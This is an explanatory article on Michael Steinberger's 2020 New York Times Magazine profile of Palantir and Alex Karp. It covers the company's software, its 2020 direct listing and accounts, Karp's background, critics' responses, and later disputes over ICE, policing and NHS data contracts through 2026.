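# Michael Steinberger's 2020 New York Times Magazine profile of Palantir and Alex Karp

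## Palantir when it went public in 2020

In October 2020 The New York Times Magazine ran a cover story by the journalist Michael Steinberger on Palantir Technologies, a US company, and its chief executive, Alex Karp. Palantir makes software that combines and analyses data its clients already hold. Its clients include armies, police forces, banks and aircraft makers. The company was founded in 2003 and for most of its history had told the public little about its finances or customers. That changed when it went public. Its shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 September 2020, a few weeks before the article appeared.

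### Founders and first money

Five men usually get the credit for founding Palantir: Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Karp; Stephen Cohen; Joe Lonsdale; and Nathan Gettings, a PayPal engineer. Thiel took the name from a seeing stone in J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction. He thought software like PayPal's, which spotted fraudulent payments, could help investigators find terrorists without violating civil liberties. In 2004 he paid for a prototype, which Gettings built with Lonsdale and Cohen, both Stanford students.

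Venture capital firms showed little interest in Palantir. Thiel and his fund covered most of the initial cost of about $30 million, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, put in about $2 million. In-Q-Tel also introduced the company to analysts at the intelligence agencies, and for two years Palantir kept revising its software to meet their demands. The introductions probably mattered more than the money. In-Q-Tel did not get a board seat, because Palantir offered none to its early investors.

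Karp was an unusual person to put in charge because he had no technical or business training. He had studied philosophy, then law at Stanford, where he met Thiel, and then earned a doctorate in social theory in Frankfurt. But he had run a small investment firm for wealthy Europeans and had helped Thiel find backers for a fund called Clarium Capital. Thiel had known him for more than a decade when he chose him.

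At least four versions of Palantir's founding story exist, and the official record does not settle which is right. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the disclosure it had to file with US regulators before its shares could trade, lists Karp as a co-founder and a director since 2003. Other accounts have Thiel hiring him in 2004. The filing uses the term "Founders" only for Karp, Cohen and Thiel, who share voting control, and so leaves out Lonsdale and Gettings. Any neat account of who thought of what deserves some caution, even one from the founders.

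### What the software does

Palantir's basic business is data integration, which means linking records from separate databases so that people can search and analyse them together.

Suppose police investigating a smuggling ring have three records in separate databases. A phone list has a number under the name M. Varga. A travel record shows that a Maria Varga flew to Rotterdam on 3 March and gave the airline the same number. A bank record for a small import firm lists that number as the contact and shows a $40,000 deposit on 4 March. None of these records is suspicious on its own. An officer working by hand would have to search each database and happen to notice the repeated number. Software that links the databases finds the match and shows that one woman is connected to the phone, the flight and the firm, which received a large deposit the day after she travelled.

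This lead could be wrong. The number might belong to the firm's front desk, and Maria Varga might be an employee who had nothing to do with the deposit, so the officer needs to be able to trace every item back to its source record. Palantir described its software in similar terms, saying that it turns rows in a table into "objects" such as people and events, draws the relationships between them, and keeps a history of where each piece of data came from.

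Two safeguards apply here. Access controls are software settings that determine which records each user may see. A junior officer might see Varga's phone and flight records but not the bank record until a supervisor approves access for this one case. An audit trail records who searched for or changed what, and when. If the same officer later looks up a neighbour's number, the search stays on file, and an inspector can ask about it.

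Both were in Palantir's products by 2020, and the filing described them at length. They included permissions that expire or apply only to a stated purpose, and a screen where oversight officials without technical skills can review what users have done. How much protection this gives depends on the client, who sets the permissions and has to employ someone to read the logs. Palantir acknowledged this in its risk factors, writing that it could not guarantee that customers would use its products in ways consistent with the company's values. It also stressed that it does not collect, mine or sell data itself. That is accurate in the example, where the phone company, the airline and the bank collected the data. But the suspicion about Varga came from linking their records, which is the service Palantir sells.

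The company had two main products. Gotham, the older one, is for defence, intelligence and police work. The Varga inquiry is a typical Gotham problem because the user wants to know who is connected to whom. Gotham includes a whiteboard-like screen for exploring networks of people, a shared live map for planning operations, and a version that soldiers can run offline on a rugged laptop.

Foundry is for companies and civilian agencies, whose users are more likely to ask about parts, shipments or costs. Palantir illustrated this with the Airbus A350, an aircraft with five million parts that hundreds of teams build in four countries. In another of its examples, an engineer deciding whether to recall a car airbag needs to see the supplier, the version of the part and every other vehicle that has the same airbag, because a serial number alone is of no use to her. The technique is the same as in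 the police case. The division between the products is not strict, since Palantir also offered Gotham to banks for fraud investigations, and several government customers used Foundry.

### The direct listing and the accounts

Palantir went public in 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders such as employees and early investors sell shares they already own and no bank underwrites the sale. In an ordinary initial public offering, a company usually raises money by creating new shares and selling them through investment banks. As underwriters, the banks gauge demand among large investors, set a price, take on some of the risk that the shares will not sell, and may buy shares in the first days to steady the price. Axios' *Palantir files to go public* described direct listing as a rare alternative that typically raises no new capital. Palantir already held about $1.5 billion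 in cash at the end of June 2020, having raised about $538 million from private share sales in the previous six months.

Without underwriters there is no offer price. The exchange gathers buy and sell orders, and a designated market maker, the firm responsible for orderly trading in the share, looks for the price at which they meet. The New York Stock Exchange published a "reference price" of $7.25 the day before trading began. Renaissance Capital's *Palantir's NYSE reference price is set at $7.25* (2020) cautioned that this was neither an offering price nor the opening price, and said it would value the company at more than $15 billion. Chapman's *Palantir shares are up big on first day of trading* (2020) reported that trading opened at $10, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) gave the close as $9.50. The close was 31% above the reference price but 5% below the first public trade. It was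 also well above the average of $5.35 that buyers had paid in private deals earlier in the year.

The filing of 25 August gave outsiders their first detailed look at the business. These are the headline figures, of which the half-year ones are unaudited:

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $595.4 million | $580.0 million |
| 2019 | $742.6 million | $579.6 million |
| First half of 2019 | $322.7 million | $280.5 million |
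| First half of 2020 | $481.2 million | $164.7 million |

Palantir's revenue grew by 25% in 2019 and by 49% in the first half of 2020. But the company had lost money every year since it was founded, and its accumulated deficit had reached almost $4 billion. Palantir pointed out that it would have made $17.2 million in the first half of 2020 excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. That is a generous way to count, because that cost was $182 million. The listing would also trigger a charge of about $579 million for share awards that employees could collect only once the company went public, roughly as much as the company lost in 2019.

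Palantir had 125 customers in the first half of 2020. The top twenty brought in an average of $24.8 million each in 2019, or two-thirds of all revenue, and the top three accounted for 28%. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that this concentration raised questions about whether Palantir could grow like other technology companies. The doubt has some merit, because a typical software firm sells the same product to thousands of buyers at little extra cost, whereas Palantir sent engineers to army bases and factories and often ran trials for months at little or no charge. Palantir replied, in effect, that this was changing, since the average time to install its software had fallen more than five-fold in a year, to 14 days. That is encouraging, but one year of improvement is fairly weak evidence, particularly when the company measured it itself.

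Buyers of the new shares got very little say in the company. Under the structure in the filing, Karp, Cohen and Thiel could together control up to 49.999999% of the votes as long as they and certain affiliates held a minimum number of shares, initially 100 million. Palantir acknowledged that this would in effect let the three men decide any matter put to shareholders. The founders had also kept investors off the board in the early years.

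### Denver and the quarrel with Silicon Valley

In August 2020, Palantir moved its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Denver, Colorado. In a letter to investors at the front of the filing, Karp wrote that Palantir began in Silicon Valley but shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments."

One part of his complaint concerned business. The big consumer internet companies make their money from what they know about their users, while Palantir, he wrote, had repeatedly turned down chances to collect or sell data. He found it perverse that work for defence and intelligence agencies had become controversial when companies that depend on advertising were commonplace. Defense One's *Palantir draws back the veil, Drone maker layoffs, New START’s expiration costs* (2020) interpreted this as a criticism of technology firms that had resisted such work.

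Karp also argued that Silicon Valley's engineers should not decide the questions about security and privacy raised by software for surveillance and for attacks by soldiers. He granted that these questions are hard, but said the engineers "do not know more about how society should be organized". On this view, a company that refuses to serve its own government is making a decision that belongs to the public.

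The argument is serious, but Palantir did not follow it fully. The company declined to work with adversaries of the United States and had ruled out selling in some countries, so it too was making political judgements about who should have its software. Shen (2020), in *Palantir’s filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley*, remarked that the letter was far from the usual message to investors and took much of its language from political writing. The letter was still part of a document for prospective shareholders, and the company's accounts showed a less purely patriotic business. In 2019 commercial customers supplied 53% of revenue, and 60% of revenue came from outside the United States. The government share was growing, however, and reached about 54% in the first half of 2020, according to Axios. One cause was a lawsuit that Palantir had won against the US Army in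 2016, which obliged the Army to consider commercial products before commissioning its own. Palantir's Army accounts brought in $51.9 million in the decade or so up to September 2018, when an appeal court upheld the ruling, and $134.5 million in the following 21 months.

### A secretive company opens up, partly

Defense One called the business "notoriously secretive", and Chapman wrote of a 17-year tradition of secrecy. Palantir attributed the lack of public information to the sensitivity of its customers' work and to contracts that limited what it could disclose. Both constraints remained after it went public, but it now also had a legal duty to publish information. In the autumn of 2020, a reporter could look up audited accounts, the terms of the founders' control and Karp's pay for 2019 ($12.1 million, including about $1.5 million for personal security), and could expect regular reports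 from then on. The filing also named customers a reporter could call, including Airbus, BP, Credit Suisse and the Danish National Police. Palantir had more reason than before to explain itself because it wanted to interest the public in its shares, but it also warned investors that misleading press coverage could harm it and that confidentiality might prevent it from responding.

Palantir's new openness did not extend to the work that made it controversial. Its list of US government users ranges from the Army to the Department of Agriculture but includes no intelligence agencies, even though the company began by building software for them. The list names the Department of Homeland Security but not its immigration arm, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was also a client. To learn what the software did at such agencies and how well it worked, readers still depended on journalists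 who could get people to talk.

Steinberger's profile was the second of two long magazine articles about Palantir published within weeks of each other. The first, Sharon Weinberger's "Techie Software Soldier Spy", appeared in New York magazine in September 2020. Longform, a site that recommends long-form journalism, lists it under the line "Is Palantir's crystal ball just smoke and mirrors?"

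## The October 2020 article and its portrait of Karp

The New York Times published Steinberger's article online on 21 October 2020 under the headline "Does Palantir See Too Much?" It ran in print on Sunday 25 October as the magazine's cover story, retitled "The All-Seeing Eye". According to ArnoldIT's *Two Palantir Profiles* (2020), a response published the next day, the text under the print headline included the question of whether it was "dangerous to let this software know so much".

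This account relies on what other writers independently cited from the article or said about it, not on the article's own text, so it omits anything they didn't mention. Steinberger has also spoken and written about Karp many times since 2020. His later statements are easy to confuse with what he wrote in the article, so the source of each point matters.

### The writer

Steinberger was then best known for writing about wine. Simon & Schuster published his later book on Karp, and its author page, *Michael Steinberger*, lists two earlier books, one on French food and wine and the other on wine culture. He had spent several years on Wall Street before he became a journalist, and his cover stories for the magazine include profiles of Joe Biden, George Soros and Roger Federer. When he wrote about Palantir, he had more experience profiling prominent people than investigating software companies.

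Steinberger and Karp had also both attended Haverford, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp was raised in a liberal household outside Philly* describes them as classmates and quotes Steinberger as saying that the library saw a lot more of Karp than of him. They were probably not close there, since Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025) dates their first meeting to 2019. The connection is mild, but readers of a profile would want to know about it, and the article may well have told them. In his ArnoldIT response, Stephen Arnold praised a rival profile in New York magazine for having "none of that 'we were classmates stuff'", though he could have meant Karp and Thiel at law school.

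### Family, law school and politics

Karp and Thiel became friends at law school through fierce political arguments. "He was more the socialist, I was more the capitalist," Thiel told the Times in 2020. Echols (2024) quotes the remark in *Anatomy of a Silicon Valley Hawk* and adds that the two men shared a reverence for civil liberties and a belief in the superiority of Western civilisation. These shared views make their later partnership easier to understand than Thiel's remark does, because Palantir's pitch drew on both of these views rather than on either man's economics.

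Later biographical accounts also cite the article when they report that Karp has dyslexia, which he said he had struggled with from an early age, and that his mother is an African American artist. His father is a Jewish paediatrician.

Most of the detail about Karp's childhood comes from Steinberger's later interviews and his 2025 book. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Steinberger on Karp's "very left-wing household" in Philadelphia and reports that Karp and his younger brother went to antiwar and antinuclear protests. It also reports that at Haverford, Karp identified closely with his Black heritage and organised an antiracism conference at Yale. In *All your data belongs to us*, a review of the book, Vincent (2025) quotes Karp's explanation that a child who was Jewish, dyslexic, far to the left and "racially amorphous" would naturally conclude that the world was against him. Vincent takes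 the book to argue that insecurity defines Karp's character and that Palantir is a projection of it. That argument may have some merit, but Karp gave his explanation in middle age, when he was head of a company that sells protection against danger, and the explanation fits the company's business.

Karp's politics in 2019 and 2020 were hard to label. In *Palantir and the Two Forms of Synthesis*, the psychologist Howard Gardner wrote that Karp described himself as a person on the left. Steinberger's article is the only reference at the end of Gardner's essay, so the self-description probably comes from there. Axios, drawing on the 2025 book, reported that Karp still claimed to be a progressive when he met Steinberger in 2019 and voiced seemingly liberal opinions on issues such as immigration.

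Karp's US party preferences fitted the label "progressive". He said he had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and would back any Democrat against Donald Trump in 2020. His views on defence fitted it less well. In January 2019 he called Silicon Valley companies that refused to work with the US government "borderline craven", and that year he also said that in Germany he would vote for the Christian Democrats, the main centre-right party. He defended Palantir's work for ICE during the controversy over the separation of migrant families, though he called the separations a "really tough, complex, jarring moral issue". A reader in 2020 who took "progressive" to mean that Karp shared the outlook of the American left would have been misled, even before he came to support Trump.

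In Zeteo's *Meet the Man Making War Popular Again*, a later interview about the book, Steinberger recalled that Karp "in 2019 was telling me that his biggest fear was fascism". Steinberger was getting to know Karp for the article during that period, but neither Zeteo nor Axios traces the remark to the article. The remark is at least consistent with what Karp had studied. Vincent quotes Steinberger's explanation that Karp went to Frankfurt to understand why Germany "had descended into barbarism".

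### The Frankfurt doctorate

Karp submitted his doctoral thesis, *Aggression in der Lebenswelt* ("Aggression in the Life-World"), to the social sciences faculty of Goethe University (Karp, 2002). The title page lists two examiners, Karola Brede and Hans-Joachim Busch, and the subtitle describes the thesis as extending the concept of aggression in the work of Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist. The thesis does not support the popular story that Karp wrote it under Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of democracy and public debate. Habermas has six entries in the bibliography but is not listed as an examiner.

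The extent of Karp's connection to Habermas is disputed. Vincent reports that Habermas turned down a request to be the second reader of Karp's dissertation. But Karp told Steinberger that Habermas had been his doctoral adviser for a while, and that he did not understand why Habermas now played the relationship down. After Habermas died in March 2026, Karp published a memoir of those years. Unpopular Front's *Habermas's Bastards* quotes Karp's account that Habermas declined to supervise the dissertation, telling him that he could not compete with the literary critics and theorists who had recently written on the subject, and that the "sting would linger for years". Brede, a sociologist, oversaw the work instead. These accounts are compatible if Habermas gave Karp some guidance early on and then refused a formal role. Karp could fairly say that he had studied around Habermas, but calling him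 Habermas's doctoral student overstates the connection.

The thesis is about how people can say forbidden things without being punished. Karp began from the observation that some statements give the speaker psychological relief because they are obviously irrational. People who voice a taboo wish in language that formally honours their group's rules get this relief, feel more firmly part of the group and avoid the punishment they would face for breaking those rules openly. Karp called such language "jargon", a term he took from the philosopher Theodor Adorno.

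Karp's test case was a speech that the novelist Martin Walser gave in Frankfurt in October 1998, when he accepted a German book trade prize. Walser complained that intellectuals kept confronting Germans with their historical shame, and said that Auschwitz was not suited to be a "moral club". Karp thought it plainly false that anyone was forcing Walser to dwell on the Holocaust. But he argued that the speech had an enormous effect because it let listeners express resentment in the respectable form of an appeal to individual conscience, and that critics who only pointed out the falsehood had missed this.

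Several writers have looked in the thesis for the origins of Palantir. According to Vincent, the Harvard scholar Moira Weigel saw something like a precursor to data analytics in Karp's method of mapping patterns in language without asking what causes them. Steinberger calls her reading "strained and implausible" in his book. Gurr, in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities*, also thinks that Weigel overstates the likeness, and points instead to a habit of argument. In the thesis, Karp often invokes Hegel's idea of *Aufhebung*, in which a contradiction is resolved at a higher level, and he has since used the same idea to present Palantir's software as the way to have both security and civil liberties.

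Gurr's suggestion has better support because it relies on things Karp later said about the company, including a 2009 interview in which he offered to "remove the contradiction and move forward". Many people who write dissertations like finding hidden patterns, but few of them build software for intelligence agencies. Karp's habit of argument shows how he defends Palantir, but it is very little evidence of whether the defence is right.

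### Arnold's complaint about sources and omissions

Arnold's post and Gardner's essay are the only published responses from the autumn of 2020 that are easy to find, and two are too few to show how readers in general took the article.

Arnold, who writes about software for police and intelligence agencies, compared the article with New York magazine's feature of the previous month. He wrote that Steinberger "seems to have leaned heavily" on what Karp told him about himself and the company, while New York's reporter had consulted Washington insiders and done old-fashioned research. He found the two pieces otherwise much alike. Both told a similar founding story, used the Tolkien name and stressed doing good.

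He then listed events that he believed both magazines had left out:

- **Procurement.** Palantir had worked around the US government's established purchasing procedures. Arnold granted that the articles referred to its supplying software to people in war zones, but he wanted the method itself explained.
- **The i2 lawsuit.** i2 was an older company whose product, Analyst's Notebook, also mapped links between people, banks and other entities. In Arnold's telling, Palantir found a "semi-clever" way to get the details of i2's file format, a trade secret, so that Gotham could import i2 files. The case ended in a settlement with sealed terms.
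- **The HBGary affair.** In 2011, leaked emails from the security firm HBGary Federal tied Palantir and another contractor, Berico, to proposals for action against critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

Arnold had reasons to prefer the other article. New York magazine had interviewed him and the Times had not, and he had once done minor work for i2. He disclosed both facts, the first with some irritation, and acknowledged that he might have missed something in the text. His list does not support his ranking, because he made the same complaint about both magazines. The ranking depends on his remark about sources, which is an impression and not a count.

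The impression is still plausible. The profile is access journalism, which depends on the subject giving the reporter time and interviews, and Palantir's confidentiality left few other people free to talk. Relying on Karp's account of his childhood does little harm, but relying on him for the company's history is riskier because he had a stake in how it was told and other witnesses existed.

The procurement dispute is the article's least serious omission, because Palantir had won its lawsuit over the Army's duty to consider commercial products. That win also undercuts Arnold's contrast between a rule-breaking Palantir and a rule-abiding i2. The i2 case bears on whether a company that handles other people's secrets respects them, but it was settled without a public finding. HBGary would have mattered most to an article with these headlines. It concerned what Palantir's own staff had been prepared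 to do, so the company could not answer that a client had misused its tools.

In a footnote, Arnold also objected that neither writer had given enough context on competition, revenue and customer numbers. If he read them correctly, the criticism is fair, since Palantir had disclosed the revenue and customer figures in its filing two months earlier.

### Gardner's category error

Gardner, best known for his theory of multiple intelligences, used the article for a different purpose. People were asking whether Palantir does good work, and he thought the question was a category error, which means applying a description to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what colour Tuesday is.

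His first reason was that a company is not a person and deserves neither credit nor blame for how others use its products. General Motors has built vehicles that could be ambulances or tanks, and IBM has sold computers that could track health or guide missiles. His second was that even someone who knew exactly what a company did, and for whom, would still have to decide what counts as good, since the same kind of missile could be aimed at Osama bin Laden or at the Pope.

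Gardner separated "AI synthesis", in which a program finds patterns in more data than a person could handle, from "human synthesis", the decisions about which questions to ask, which data to include and what to do with the results. He had no objection in principle to AI synthesis, but he insisted that human synthesis must stay with people who answer for the consequences, even when the calculation is too complex for them to follow.

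Calling a company's work good or bad is not a category error, because the judgment is usually about decisions by its managers and staff, who are persons in the ordinary sense. Disagreement about what is good does not make the question meaningless either, since the same disagreement arises over the work of a single doctor or soldier. One of Gardner's own examples also counts against him, because the people who build a tank know that they are not building an ambulance.

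Palantir is a harder case for his argument than General Motors. A carmaker normally sells a finished vehicle and has no part in how buyers use it. Palantir's engineers work on the client's premises, and by refusing to serve adversaries of the United States, the company concedes that the use of its product is partly its concern. Vincent rejects the defence that Palantir merely provides tools, arguing that the tool's design will steer officials who lack the expertise to judge which conclusions the data can support. This may not happen at every client, but it is a reason to ask who trained the officials and who checked the results.

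Gardner also described the technology somewhat inaccurately. He compared Palantir's work to deep learning programs that recognise faces or win at Go without anyone being able to explain how. Much of what the company sold in 2020 was more ordinary. Vincent calls it "Google for chaotic organisations", and paraphrases a CIA analyst who was pleased that a search for a name also returned misspelled versions. In the smuggling example, the officer can trace the link between Maria Varga and the import firm to a phone number in three records, which makes it harder for anyone to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

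Gardner's questions still apply, including who chooses the problem, who decides what data goes in, who owns it and who acts on the result. In the Varga case, the police chose the problem, a supervisor released the bank record, and an officer decided whether a shared number justified a closer look at her. Palantir's engineers may have helped decide which databases to connect. Each of these people can be held responsible for part of the outcome, and so can the executives who took the police on as a client.

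## Government data and civil liberties, from 2020 to 2026

By the time The New York Times asked in a headline whether Palantir sees too much, immigrant rights groups had been saying so for about two years, mainly because of the company's work for ICE. Other critics objected to how police forces used the software. The pandemic brought Palantir into public health in 2020, and critics raised the same concerns about that work.

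### The disputes of 2020

In 2018 Mijente, a Latino activist group, joined two immigrant rights organisations in commissioning a report on technology companies that they believed were assisting ICE. The report included Palantir and Amazon, according to Fortune (2019). Mijente examined Palantir's government contracts in another report the following year. For *The seer and the seen*, Iliadis and Acker (2022) searched federal procurement records and found 81 Palantir contracts with ICE between 2007 and 2021, worth $172 million.

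Critics of Palantir's work for ICE pointed to particular operations, including a raid on 680 migrant workers in Mississippi on 7 August 2019. The ICE unit responsible used Palantir's software to investigate targets and compile evidence, though this does not establish how much the software contributed to the raid. Amnesty International tied the company to operations "targeting parents and caregivers of unaccompanied migrant children". Some Palantir employees signed petitions against the ICE work or resigned over it. Before Palantir listed its shares, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company over secrecy and human rights abuses.

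The argument about policing was mostly about prediction. In New Orleans, Palantir's software combined police records with city data on matters such as infrastructure and health services. Iliadis and Acker, citing the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, report that it identified roughly 3,000 residents as likely homicide victims, and that the city's health department then concentrated on high-risk schools. Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025) describes a secret six-year programme there that also analysed social media and tried to predict who would commit crimes. Critics said the programme entrenched racial bias, which Palantir denied. The two accounts differ on whether the software identified likely victims or likely offenders, which could determine whether the people it listed got help or a visit from the police.

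Palantir won or renewed US contracts to track Covid-19 data and supply chains. In March 2020 it offered Britain's National Health Service (NHS) free help building a Covid-19 data store. That December it received a two-year contract worth £23.5 million to continue the work, and the campaign group Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy sued. Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, later compared the free work to a magazine subscription whose first issues cost little or nothing. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer at the time, told MPs that accepting such offers "is usually a mistake that we repent of later".

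Writers who cite Steinberger's article say very little about how it handled government data and civil liberties. Arnold mentions the use of Palantir's software in war zones, and Gardner discusses the company's morals in general terms. Iliadis and Acker cite the article once, as a rare interview with the company's leadership, in a list of material that campaigns against Palantir used. None of these writers credits the article with new findings about ICE, the police or the NHS, though it may well have discussed them.

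### Palantir's defence and the reply

Palantir defends itself by saying that it only helps organisations use their own data, and does not collect, store or sell any. Steinberger made the same point in a January 2026 PBS interview with Rogin and Corkery before he said anything critical. LexisNexis, by contrast, sells records to law enforcement. Palantir's description of itself fits badly with an episode in 2013 and 2014, when one of its employees in London worked with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica on an app that harvested the personal data of more than 50 million Facebook users. Palantir said that he had acted "in an entirely personal capacity", but a whistleblower told British MPs that senior Palantir staff had also worked on the data.

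The next argument is that the client owns the data. Palantir and the NHS both stress that the company has no rights to patients' records, and several former employees told Prospect that nobody worries about Microsoft stealing their spreadsheets. Prospect replies that Microsoft does not send engineers to sit beside Excel users. That is a fair point about access, though an engineer who can see a record still has no right to take it. Ownership is a weaker protection when a contract ends. According to Iliadis and Acker, the New York Police Department and other clients had trouble securing their analytics data after leaving Palantir. A police force that keeps its records but loses the connections its analysts drew between them has lost much of what it paid for.

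Palantir points to its access controls and audit trails. Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel, *The Contrarian*, credits Karp with insisting on them while Thiel was sceptical. A former engineer told Chafkin that government clients would suggest looking up ex-girlfriends. Palantir's staff would remind them that the software logged searches, "and then allow them to look up whoever they wanted". This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with how the company now describes its role.

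Steinberger replied in the same PBS interview that "Palantir doesn't police the use of its own technology" and that clients decide how rigorously to enforce the privacy controls. He said Karp's pitch was essentially "trust me" and that there had been instances of abuse. Palantir does not really dispute the point about policing. Futurism, drawing on reporting by Wired, quotes an executive who told worried staff in January 2026 that the company does not take the position of "policing the use of our platform for every workflow", and that there would always be "bad apples". The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether Palantir, knowing this about its clients, has done enough.

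An audit trail is useful after the event. In the smuggling inquiry, it could support a disciplinary case against the officer who looked up a neighbour, and a court could use it to trace how Maria Varga came under suspicion. Officers may also behave better if they expect someone to check. But an agency that does not want to find abuse can leave the log unread.

A log is also of little use against a search that the rules allow. If a government lets immigration officers search health insurance records for home addresses, an inspector who reads the whole log will find nothing irregular. Some patients may stop seeing a doctor for fear of being found, and the log will not show that harm. Access controls fail in the same way, because the client sets the permissions and can widen them.

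In such cases, Palantir argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide policy. Mosley told MPs in July 2025 that Palantir does not "pick and choose" which government policies to support. Less than three months later, he said it would not bid for work on Britain's planned digital identity scheme because the governing party had not put the scheme to voters. He presented this as consistent with the company's policy. That seems inconsistent, since deciding which policies have enough of a mandate is a way of choosing among them.

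### Evidence that does not come from executives

Academic researchers have mostly had to study Palantir from the outside. The sociologist Sarah Brayne came closest to seeing the software in use, interviewing officers and watching demonstrations during fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department. According to Iliadis and Acker's summary of her findings, the system sat on top of the department's existing databases, which Palantir did not own, and let officers search records together instead of one at a time, as they had before. This supports the company's account of who holds the data. However, a Palantir engineer who ran a sample search for her described it as "dragnet surveillance", whereas Steinberger reports Karp's pitch that the software finds the guilty without pulling millions of innocent people into a dragnet. Brayne studied a single police force, and her method is better at showing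 how officers work than at measuring how often the software misleads them.

Knight and Gekker (2020), in *Mapping Interfacial Regimes of Control*, studied Investigative Case Management, the system Palantir built for ICE to manage its cases. They used documents to trace how the system connects to other databases inside and outside the government's control, and concluded that it has a role in the surveillance of citizens as well as immigrants. Documents can establish that these connections exist, but not how often agents use them or what happens to the people whose records come up.

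Iliadis and Acker collected every Palantir patent document on Google Patents that contained the word "ontology", the company's term for its model of people, events and the relationships between them. As of August 2020, there were 155 such documents, with more than 2.5 million words in total. They then ran a topic model on the text. This kind of program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and researchers decide what each group is about. Some of the 20 resulting topics are mundane, such as storage devices. Others include linking records about people and events, filtering by location, and detecting healthcare fraud.

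They concluded that all 155 documents describe some form of digital surveillance. That finding depends on a definition broad enough to include software for catching fraudulent traders. A passage they quote from one patent is more informative than the word counts. It proposes using credit bureaus, web browsing history and interactions on Facebook, LinkedIn and Instagram to build up information about consumers.

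The study has limits, several of which Iliadis and Acker acknowledge. Companies patent things they never build, and only 51 of the documents recorded a granted patent. Their counts of company names also need careful interpretation, because the words that most often appear near "Microsoft" include "page", "printed" and "retrieved", which probably come from reference lists rather than plans to monitor anyone. They also treat Palantir's long list of contracts as some evidence that the software works, though contracts are better evidence of sales than of effectiveness.

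On health, *Traveling technology and perverted logics* (2024) argues that critics have worried too much about data protection. It warns of a "sphere transgression", in which a company carries power it gained in one area of life into another where different values should apply. The public may get little in return, the company may come to dominate, and health services may grow dependent on it. The paper's argument is ethical, and it doesn't measure any of these risks. In November 2023 the NHS awarded a consortium led by Palantir a contract worth an estimated £330 million to link data from hospitals and other services across England. The award is consistent with the paper's argument, but the NHS may also have bought more because it was satisfied with Palantir's earlier work. Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the pandemic, says Palantir did "amazing work".

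### Federal contracts in 2025 and 2026

Palantir's business with the US government grew quickly during Donald Trump's second term. The company made a deal with the Army (Sulkin, *Palantir Has Lots of Enemies. Do They Even Know What It Does?*, 2025) and won a contract for ImmigrationOS, a platform for tracking immigrants' movements (Fortune, 2026). It also reached agreements with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE (SiliconANGLE, *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics*, 2026), and the Department of Agriculture (GovCon Wire).

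| Client | Agreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Deal signed in 2025 | $10 billion |
| ICE | ImmigrationOS, through 2027 | $30 million |
| DHS | Five-year purchasing agreement, February 2026 | Up to $1 billion |
| Department of Agriculture | Purchasing agreement, April 2026 | $300 million |

The DHS and Agriculture deals are blanket purchase agreements, which fix prices and terms in advance. Agencies then place separate orders, so the headline sum is not money Palantir has received. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, lists only 10% of the DHS ceiling as used.

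The DHS agreement also lets agencies within the department buy Palantir's software without holding a new competition each time. The federal procurement record, FPDS (2026), lists the agreement as both "Full and Open Competition" and "Only One Source". The first label probably reflects the broader government contract under which DHS placed this one. In October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition for the system that tracks its screening of visa holders and applicants, and moved the work to Foundry. Tang (2026) reported in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that the published justification gave no price, timetable or reason for choosing Palantir.

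### What ICE does with the software now

Palantir could once say that its work for ICE was mainly about serious crime. In April 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published an internal company page describing years of support for Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that pursues drug smuggling, human trafficking and child exploitation.

That description no longer covers Palantir's work for ICE. In January 2026, 404 Media revealed that Palantir had built ICE an app called ELITE, which deportation officers carry on their phones. It combines data from government agencies and other sources, produces dossiers on people ICE may want to deport, maps them and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. Fortune, citing 404 Media, reported that the data includes records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis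 Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes procurement records in which ICE also planned to buy commercial data for a Palantir platform. Palantir does not sell data, but its software gives ICE a reason to buy more.

The reporting on Medicaid describes the clearest case of a worry from 2020 coming true. Critics had feared that information people gave for one purpose would help the government find and deport them.

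ICE's access controls also appear to have been loose. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) quotes a deportation officer who said that new recruits could open ELITE "without full background clearance". ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees. Five ICE officials, each in a different region, said that officers with incomplete background checks were still working in their areas. Most of this testimony is anonymous, but the agreement between regions makes it more credible. Loftus also reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of ELITE. Neither DHS nor Palantir answered his questions. The software can restrict access to vetted staff, but only if the agency limits who gets a login.

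The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that some Palantir employees still had concerns about ImmigrationOS seven months into the project. In January 2026, an employee asked an executive about a video in which an ICE agent told an onlooker that they were now in a database of domestic terrorists. Futurism reported that the executive denied Palantir was behind any such database, but nobody outside the company and the government can check that denial.

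### A master database

In June 2025, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Karp about press reports that Palantir was helping the Internal Revenue Service build a searchable database of taxpayers' records. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), they called it part of a government-wide "mega-database". According to Common Dreams, they asked for a list of all Palantir's federal contracts and asked whether the company had any "red line" on human rights. *Democrats Probe Palantir About IRS Taxpayer Database* (Farrell, 2025) reported that Palantir denied the claims almost immediately, saying that it "is not building a master database".

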